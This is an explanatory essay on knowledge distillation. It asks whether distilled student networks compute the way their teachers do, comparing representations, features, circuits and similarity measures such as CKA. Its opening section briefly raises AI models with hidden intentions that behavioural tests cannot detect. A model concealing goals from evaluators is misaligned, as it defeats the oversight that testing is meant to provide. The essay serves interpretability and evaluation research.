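# Do distilled students compute the way their teachers do? Representations, features and circuits compared

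## What distillation copies, and what it means for two networks to work the same way

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less compute to run. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a large ensemble of models into a single small one when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought that equating a network's knowledge with its parameter values had held researchers back. They instead treated the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network could also learn.

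That definition leaves out how the student gets from input to output. The student might go through the same intermediate steps as the teacher, or it might reach nearly the same answers through different steps.

The difference matters to anyone who judges a student by its teacher. Suppose a company tests a large model for months, then releases a small one distilled from it after a much lighter check. If the student computes the way the teacher does, there is some reason to expect the testers' findings to hold for the student too, even on inputs nobody tried. If only the outputs match, the findings hold about as far as somebody has checked the match. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that behavioural tests cannot settle, among other things, whether a model has hidden intentions or lacks a capability. Testers would most like to carry over these verdicts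 from the teacher, though carrying over a verdict about goals takes a further argument. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hope to go in the other direction, by studying a small network and applying the findings to a large one that works the same way.

### The distillation loss

A classifier finishes by computing a score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities:

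$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely answers get a larger share.

Distillation depends on those unlikely answers. An image classifier will hardly ever take a BMW for a garbage truck, as Hinton and colleagues point out, but it is still many times likelier to do that than to take it for a carrot. Ratios like this one carry information about how the classifier generalises. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a cat picture for which a teacher's probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. An ordinary training label contains only the word "cat". The usual loss combines the two sources:

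$$L = -\log q_y + \lambda\, T^2 \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The term $-\log q_y$ penalises the student for giving the correct answer $y$ a low probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$, both at temperature $T$, and is zero when the two are equal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours matching the teacher.

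Two students can both give "cat" a probability of 0.70 but divide the rest differently. One gives fox, dog and rabbit 0.10 each, and the other gives them 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The label term is 0.36 for both, so it does not distinguish them. At temperature 1 the KL term is 0.096 for the student with the even spread and 0.003 for the one that has learned the resemblance to a fox. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to about 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives the small ones more influence on training. This helps when the teacher is very confident, because at temperature 1 probabilities of one in a million barely affect the loss. The gradients from the softened targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so the KL term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate.

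An early experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits shows that a teacher's outputs can carry much more than the answers on the training inputs. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The result concerns only outputs, however, and a student could achieve it with hidden layers quite unlike the teacher's.

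### What the student gets from each kind of distillation

A language model does the same thing one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its possible answers are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so a student that trains on the teacher's probabilities receives tens of thousands of numbers at every position in a text. The student needs access to those numbers and, in the simplest case, the same vocabulary as the teacher.

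Training on the teacher's text needs neither. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) describes a method in which the teacher generates outputs for the training inputs and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary data. The student sees one token per position, without the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. In principle, a large enough sample of the teacher's text would reveal those probabilities, but a long text hardly ever recurs word for word, so the student sees only one draw from most of the distributions it is supposed to learn.

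Both methods usually take their contexts from the teacher or from a reference text. Once deployed, the student continues from its own words, so an early mistake can put it in a context it never saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself, using the teacher's probabilities to correct each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, and the on-policy version to having someone grade each of your moves. It also quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. On competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Fu, Huang and colleagues find the same method or close variants in public reports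 on MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

On-policy distillation affects what the student copies in two ways. First, the student learns from the teacher's behaviour on texts the teacher would never have written, where that behaviour may be poor. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites work in which a teacher became less accurate at continuing the student's reasoning as the student's part grew longer. Second, on-policy distillation tends to use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps student and teacher. The usual direction penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce, and the reverse direction penalises it for giving high probability to outputs the teacher is unlikely to produce. If a student is too limited to match a teacher that has two good ways of answering, the usual loss pushes it to cover both badly,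 while the reverse loss can let it settle on one and drop the other.

In all of these methods the student learns from outputs, and feature matching also trains it on the teacher's hidden activations. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, trained a thin student to predict the activations of one of the teacher's hidden layers from a hidden layer of its own. Since the student's layer was smaller, they put an extra learned map between the two. The general form, in the notation of Fang and colleagues, adds a penalty $d(A\,h_S(x),\, h_T(x))$, where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the activations of student and teacher on input $x$, $A$ is the map and $d$ is a distance. The student's activations don't have to match the teacher's directly, as long as $A$ can turn them into the teacher's.

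### Parts of a network, and two ways of testing them

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are the layer's activations, and the pattern they form is its representation of that input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Because layers only add to this stream, researchers can split its final state into contributions from individual components.

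An attention head is one such component. For each token, it computes a weight for every token it can attend to, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Blocks called MLPs sit between the attention steps and transform the information at each token separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Single neurons are a poor guide to features, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because layers store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the associated behaviour.

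A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with their connections, that carries out a particular task. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. One head records at each position which token came before it. The other, the induction head, uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

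Finding a feature or component that activates on the right inputs shows only a correlation, so researchers intervene to find causes. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a random input, and see how the network's performance suffers. Ablating a component that matters may have little effect, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

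Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change it. If the answer doesn't change, the information was somewhere else.

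### Levels of agreement

"Working the same way" can mean several things, which later comparisons tend to run together:

- Outputs on the training inputs: the two networks give nearly the same probabilities on the data used for distillation.
- Outputs on altered inputs: they still agree on inputs unlike that data, such as corrupted, rephrased or unusual ones.
- Representations up to a linear map: a single matrix converts one network's activations in some layer into the other's, for all inputs at once.
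- Features: both encode the same properties, and those properties have the same effects on behaviour.
- Circuits: corresponding components carry out the same steps.
- Weights: the parameters themselves are equal.

Comparisons allow for a linear map because the raw activation values are partly arbitrary. Neurons have no natural order, and the next layer can cancel out a linear change in the one before it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes an ongoing dispute over which maps to allow, since a general linear map changes distances and angles between inputs while a rotation keeps them.

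Two networks with the same architecture and equal weights agree at every other level, but agreement at those levels does not guarantee equal weights. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. When the student is smaller than its teacher, a weight-by-weight comparison is not defined.

Two networks that agree on the training inputs may disagree on others. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree only because the inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out differences. The one fairly dependable inference they give from outputs to representations is that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference. Similar outputs do not imply similar representations. Exactly equal outputs on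 every input would, under a mild condition, fix the last layer's representation up to a linear map. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal outputs do not, and a distilled student's outputs are only ever nearly equal to its teacher's.

Shared features are easier to infer from matching representations. If an invertible matrix relates two layers exactly, any property represented as a direction in one is also a direction in the other. But the matrix may shrink that direction, so a feature that is strong in the teacher can be faint in the student. The match also does not show that the student's later layers use the feature. A student with narrower layers cannot have an invertible match to the teacher's full space, so it loses any directions that do not fit.

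Circuits are even harder to compare. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their designs sort the numbers and check the result, and two count, looking for duplicates. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish sorters from counters, but representations could. To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva altered parts of each that the task does not depend on, which produced many versions with the same algorithm. They then measured whether representation similarity could distinguish one network's versions from the other's, with a score of 1 meaning that it could not. Sorters compared with counters averaged 0.01, and the different sorting designs compared with each other averaged 0.43. Sun and Toneva compared whole families of versions because one algorithm can run on many circuits, and one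 circuit can fit more than one description.

Two networks that share a complete circuit for a task will agree on that task, but they may differ on others. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a circuit search can return a substantially different circuit for the same network when it is run on different but equivalent examples. A difference between a student's circuit and its teacher's may therefore come from the choice of examples. Repeating the search on the teacher with different examples would show how much its own circuit varies.

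### Compared with what?

Suppose a student's hidden layers score 0.9 for similarity to its teacher's. Whether this shows that distillation transferred the teacher's internals depends on two other scores: the student's similarity to itself before distillation, and its similarity to an unrelated network that learned the same kind of task without this teacher.

The student's state before distillation matters because students rarely start from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment began with Qwen3-8B-Base, and the teacher that worked best was Qwen3-8B, which is the same base network after further training. Such a pair would be similar internally before distillation began. If the distilled student is still closer to its original state than to the teacher, distillation has mostly adjusted what was already there. A selection effect may add to the similarity between students and teachers.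 *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation succeeds when student and teacher already have compatible patterns of thinking, so the pairs that people study are probably ones that were similar to begin with.

The unrelated network serves as a baseline. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that similar circuits, including induction heads, recur in models of different makes and sizes, so finding them in both student and teacher is weak evidence of copying. Sun and Toneva also ran their test on two families of ordinary language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The test rated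 Pythia-160M as equivalent to Pythia-2.8B on this task, although neither was distilled from the other. They do share a design and a training corpus. If the small model had been distilled from the large one, the same score would have looked like evidence that the student had learned the teacher's method.

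## Why matching outputs does not fix what happens inside

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside, even when they are small enough to work out by hand. Suppose three networks each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They are linear, so each layer only multiplies by weights and adds. Network A copies its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ into its hidden units and adds them. Network B triples the second hidden unit and divides its outgoing weight by three, so its output matches A's. Network C has the same hidden layer as A but subtracts instead of adding.

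| Network | Hidden layer for input (2, 1) | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| B | (2, 3) | (1, 1/3) | 3 |
| C | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |

A and B give the same output for every input, because B's outgoing weight cancels the tripling. A and C have the same hidden layer but compute different functions. CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers represent the same inputs, is exactly 1 for A and C and lower for A and B. A score unaffected by invertible linear maps would rate all three hidden layers as equivalent, since tripling one unit is such a map. It would miss the subtraction, because C differs from A only in its outgoing weights.

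### How much freedom a hidden layer has

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of alternatives for linear networks with one hidden layer, trained to minimise squared error. It assumes only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ holds the incoming weights and $W_2$ the outgoing ones. Replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the product unchanged. Applying this change to A, with a $Q$ that triples the second unit, gives B.

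Hidden layers can differ even more when the task ignores part of the input. Addition doesn't require the difference between the two numbers, but A's hidden layer carries it along with the sum. A fourth network, D, could store $0.84(x_1+x_2)$ in one hidden unit, leave the other at zero and multiply by 1.19 at the end. Its outputs would equal A's, but no linear map could recover A's hidden layer from D's, because D's doesn't contain the difference. To show how loosely outputs constrain the hidden layer, Braun and colleagues took a network that had learned a small hierarchy of items and rearranged its hidden representations into the outline of an elephant without changing its outputs.

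They then asked what might single out one solution. Good performance on further data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, which depends only on the product $W_2W_1$ and so is equal for A, B and D. Noise in the weights does. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, it adds an expected error that grows with

$$\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$$

where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. For the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this comes to 4 for A, 11.1 for B and 2.8 for D. No network that adds can do better than D, and the only others that do as well have D's hidden layer rotated. The best subtracting network keeps the difference and drops the sum. Its hidden layer puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) at opposite points, whereas D's puts them at the same point. Among networks that are this economical, the hidden layer does reveal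 the function.

Choosing the smallest total squared weights also fixes the hidden layer up to a rotation. This is the same hidden layer as before if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and generally a different one otherwise. So two networks can compute the same function, each minimal by its own criterion, and still have hidden layers that differ by more than a rotation.

A common way to compare networks is to check how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden layer from another's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the result depended mostly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

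Changing a nonlinear network's hidden activations can also leave its predictions unchanged. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed it so that its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. The probabilities could still have changed, but they also altered the hidden layer in ways that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

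### Many circuits in one network

Two networks with different geometry might still carry out the same steps. To compare those steps, we have to find a circuit in each network, and a single network may contain many valid ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to check every candidate circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

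They searched in two directions. First, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under patching. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements.

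As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates.

That last result gives some hope that a language model has less freedom in how it computes than a network that computes only XOR, because its neurons have much more to do, but the evidence so far is against relying on this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with the input sample, found signs of the same non-uniqueness in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

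The numbers depend on a lenient test. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the task, but not that the whole network relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem overdetermination, meaning that several pathways could each produce the behaviour without the others. More targeted interventions, such as disabling one pathway and checking whether another takes over, can reduce the problem.

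These counts make a comparison between a student and its teacher harder to interpret. If each network contains dozens of perfect circuits, whether the two reported circuits match depends partly on which ones the search returned. The counts all come from single networks, so they do not show that a student and its teacher compute differently.

### When two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva respond by comparing the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation describes its computation faithfully, and they count two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. They define the distance between two interpretations as the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

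Nobody can list all the implementations, so their test samples them:

1. Alter parts of network 1 that lie outside its circuit, which gives a variant with the same interpretation.
2. Check whether network 1's representations are closer, under the best linear map, to those of its own variant than to those of network 2.
3. Do the same starting from network 2, and repeat both checks many times.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so the two frequencies add up to about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, they add up to 2. The score is 1 minus the absolute difference between this sum and 1, so it is about 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

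Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that link the distance between interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, to the distance between representations, $d_{\text{repr}}$:

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - s}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + s + 2\omega$$

The slack $s$ is the largest gap between the two networks' outputs plus two terms for how far each network's layers are from being a linear function of its output, and its output from being a linear function of its layers. $L$ measures how sharply representations can change when a circuit changes slightly. Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering a circuit's relevant activations from the representations.

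Distillation shrinks the gap between outputs, which makes the left-hand side of the inequality more useful. If a student matches its teacher's outputs closely but its representations are still far from the teacher's, the two have different interpretations. The right-hand side is less helpful, because similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only when $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small, and better distillation does not shrink them. The linearity assumption is also hard to satisfy in early layers, which hold plenty of information that the output does not reflect. The sampling test needs a circuit for each network, so an arbitrary choice among valid circuits can affect the score.

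### What a finite experiment can establish

Everything so far assumes that an experimenter can inspect a model's internals. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask what anyone could conclude without that access, and how many trials it would take with it.

The central example compares two systems of noisy on-off units. In the first, four units each read the other three and respond to whether an odd number of them is on, so signals travel in loops. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Two update steps after the input, the outputs of the two systems have exactly the same probabilities for every input. But the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts work as a whole, and the chain has none. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish the systems, however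 many trials are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

Their general result applies to any claim about a mechanism. It depends on $D^*$, the KL divergence between the outcomes of the real mechanism and those of the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false, under the most informative mix of experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test with error rate $\alpha$ that is certain to eventually confirm the claim needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. Distillation also minimises a KL divergence, between the outputs of teacher and student, so the better it works, the more output-only trials it takes to tell the two apart, whatever their internal computations.

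Trained networks can also behave alike but differ inside. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 small recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then measured the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time when copied from one run into another. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Three language models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set was two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and three in the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion.

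Differences of this size deserve some caution because the measure counts components that clear a threshold, and a tiny change in one head's influence can change the count. In one language model, at a 95% threshold, the count went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. A student with one more counted head than its teacher may be following nearly the same procedure.

### What a small distillation loss implies about the last layer

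In one respect, a language model's outputs constrain its internals more than network A's do, because a language model has tens of thousands of outputs and A has one. Its logit for token $y$ on input $x$ is $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of $m$ activations in the last hidden layer and $g(y)$ is the vector the model stores for $y$.

Suppose two such models have the same possible outputs and the same $m$, and assign the same probability as each other to every output on every input. Suppose also that in one of them the activations $f(x)$ span all $m$ dimensions, and so do the differences between the vectors $g(y)$. Then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for every input, where $f'$ belongs to the second model, and the inverse transpose of $A$ relates the differences between the output vectors in the same way. This holds even if the models differ in architecture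 and depth. The spanning condition rules out cases like network A, whose single output does not depend on the difference between its inputs. Language models should meet this condition easily, since they have many more tokens than dimensions.

The guarantee fails when the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models of this kind can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map brings their last layers close. For example, suppose two models arrange the same classes as directions around a circle, but in different orders, and each places every image near its own class. When both are very confident, they give almost all the probability to the right class, so their outputs differ only in the tiny probabilities of the other classes. As Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the output vectors, which makes the models more confident, the KL divergence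 fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one layer into the other, stayed below 0.002 throughout.

A milder version appeared in two image classifiers trained with different random seeds. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and the correlation between their last layers was 0.55. This pair shows that training can produce the rearrangement, but the KL divergence between their outputs was 1.1, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens when outputs nearly match.

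Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, looked for a measure of closeness that avoids the problem. They use the average squared difference between the two models' logits, each shifted to have mean zero:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2$$

The squared logit distance differs from the KL divergence most clearly on unlikely tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million, the student gives it one in a trillion, and the two otherwise agree. This mismatch adds about 0.00001 to the KL divergence but about 190 to the squared logit distance.

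A small logit distance does limit how different the last layers can be. If the teacher's logits vary in $m$ independent directions, and $\mu_m$ is their variance in the least variable of these, then

$$m_{\text{CCA}} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $m_{\text{CCA}}$ is the mean canonical correlation between the last layers of teacher and student. The guarantee weakens if the teacher barely uses one of its directions. A related theorem covers features: if a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's last layer, some linear probe can read it from the student's, with an error that shrinks with the squared logit distance.

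The KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if neither model ever gives any output a probability below some $\tau$, with $\tau$ less than 1/3. In that case

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the KL divergence by at least 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the KL divergence would have to be at most about 0.00000004. The bound can be improved only by logarithmic factors.

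Nielsen and colleagues then trained students both ways on a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs and on two image tasks:

| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Student's loss | Student's accuracy | Correlation of last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | 99.9% | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 54% | KL | 48% | 0.52 |
| | | Squared logit distance | 49% | 0.76 |
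| Bird images | 91% | KL | 93% | 0.42 |
| | | Squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

The teacher for the bird images had also learned an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. A linear probe on its last layer identified the attribute 92% of the time. Probe accuracy was 72% on the logit-trained student but only 6% on the KL-trained student, where guessing would give 3%. The KL-trained student was still slightly better at naming birds than its teacher.

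These experiments do not fully isolate the effect of the loss. On the synthetic task and the bird dataset, the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise that divergence, so part of the gap may come from easier optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models. Most of their theorems also assume that the teacher's and student's last layers have equal width, which is often not the case when the student is smaller.

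The temperature $T$ in the usual distillation loss partly connects the two measures. As $T$ grows, the softened probabilities approach uniform, and $T^2$ times their KL divergence tends to $d_{\text{logit}}^2/2k$, where $k$ is the number of possible outputs. Hinton and colleagues noted this limit in their original paper. Training on the teacher's text instead puts little weight on very unlikely tokens, since they hardly ever appear in it. But if the teacher's probabilities for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, matching them trains the student to reproduce noise.

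### Which solution training finds

These theorems show that solutions with matching outputs and different internals exist, but they don't take training into account, and training may seldom reach such solutions. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent seems to favour some solutions over others even when the loss does not distinguish them, and their digit network, trained from small random weights, learned a hidden layer that reflected the task. In synthetic experiments from 2025, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks trained from different seeds had more similar last layers. In a later paper, they cite other work in which models trained with the ordinary loss became linearly similar, although the KL bound gives no reason to expect this. They suggest that the early phase of training may be responsible.

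For layers before the last, even an exact version of the theorem is still an open problem. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what a student's earlier layers do, and the answer may well depend on its starting weights. A student that starts with a copy of the teacher's weights already has the teacher's solution and keeps it unless training moves it away. A student that starts with random weights could end up at any solution that its size, data and optimiser allow.

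## Layer-by-layer similarity scores between students and teachers

Researchers usually study a student's earlier layers by running student and teacher on the same inputs, recording each layer's activations and scoring how similar the layers are. The most common score, linear CKA, is high when inputs with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. Because it compares relations between inputs, the two layers can have different widths. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, and *Circuit Distillation* (2025) uses it to compare single attention heads.

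### How linear CKA works

Suppose an experimenter records $n$ inputs. A student layer with $p$ units gives a matrix $X$ with one row per input and $p$ columns. A teacher layer with $q$ units gives a matrix $Y$ with the same rows and $q$ columns. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that a constant offset in a unit has no effect.
2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose, which gives $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both are $n \times n$ whatever the widths of the layers. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$.
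3. Multiply $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and add up the products. The total equals the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$.
4. Divide by the lengths of $K$ and $L$, treating each as one long list of $n^2$ numbers.

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It cannot be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares.

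Rotating or reflecting a layer, which includes reordering its neurons, leaves the score unchanged because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$ for any such map $Q$. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant also leaves the score unchanged, because the constant cancels. Stretching one unit more than the others does change the score, as with network B's tripled unit.

We can compare B with A on the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), for which every column already averages zero. The first row of the matrix from step 2 is (2, 0, 0, −2) for A and (10, −8, 8, −10) for B. The products of their matching entries sum to 40, and the rows have lengths √8 and √328, so their cosine is 40/√2624, or about 0.78. The other three rows have the same totals, so 0.78 is also the score for the whole matrices. A and C score exactly 1, so CKA rates them as more similar than A and B, even though A and B compute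 the same function and A and C do not.

Experimenters also choose what counts as a row. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) uses the tokens of one text as rows, so the score describes how activations change across that text. Other studies average over the tokens and use one row per text. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Other ways to compare two layers

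Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, whose values correlate best across the inputs, then the next best pair, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the strongest one, even though such weak directions are often mostly noise. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two variants that address this, one by discarding weak directions first and the other by weighting the correlations. It also cites Kornblith's finding that CKA was better than all three methods at identifying corresponding layers.

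The Procrustes method rotates, reflects and rescales one layer until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance between them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity. The table gives the scores for A paired with B, with C, and with D, the network that adds by storing only the sum.

| Pair | Same function? | CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes similarity |
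|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| A and D | Yes | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| A and C | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is more local. For each input, it lists the inputs with the closest activations in the student layer and in the teacher layer, and the score is the share of inputs the two lists have in common. The student could arrange whole clusters of inputs differently from the teacher without much effect on this score.

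In model stitching, the experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trains a small map between them, and checks whether the combined network still does the task. Unlike the other scores, this shows whether the later layers can use the representation. Anything the later layers don't need has no effect on the result, so A and D can be stitched in either direction. But the trained map can do part of the computation itself, so A's hidden layer also stitches perfectly well into C's outgoing weights, even though those weights subtract.

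### Scores for distilled students

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) distilled a 50-layer image classifier, ResNet-50, into the 18-layer ResNet-18, using either ordinary distillation or hint matching (the form of feature matching from FitNets) at a middle layer. They also trained a ResNet-18 on labels alone. They then used 100 photographs to compute CKA between student and teacher at seven corresponding points.

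Both distilled students were more similar to the teacher than the label-trained one was. Ordinary distillation raised the scores more than hint matching did, even though hint matching trains on hidden activations. Ojha and colleagues explain that matching the outputs affects all the layers before them, whereas matching a middle layer leaves the later layers free. When the teacher was a Swin transformer, which has a quite different design, the ResNet-18 student had low similarity scores with it everywhere except at the output, and the scores were about as low without distillation.

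The paper gives these scores only as a heat map, but some of its behavioural results follow the same pattern. Ojha and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer after they changed an image's colours, which the teacher had learned to disregard. At one strength of recolouring, the figure was 61% for the label-trained student, 75% after ordinary distillation from a ResNet-50, 62% after hint matching and 62% after distillation from a Swin transformer. Better accuracy is unlikely to explain the increase in similarity, because ordinary distillation raised the ResNet-18's accuracy only from about 70% to 71%.

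Ojha and colleagues reported in an appendix that ordinary distillation aligns hidden representations. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) later found the same in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, thinking they were the first, and also tested the effect of the amount of training data. They gave students with the teacher's architecture between 2% and 100% of the teacher's data. On images, distilled students were closer to the teacher in CKA than label-trained students were, especially when data were scarce. Distilled students with different starting weights also resembled one another more than any other pair of networks did.

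Accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation here. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 photographs, students trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and distilled students about 61%. A network that has barely learned the task will be unlike any good classifier, including the teacher, for reasons unrelated to copying.

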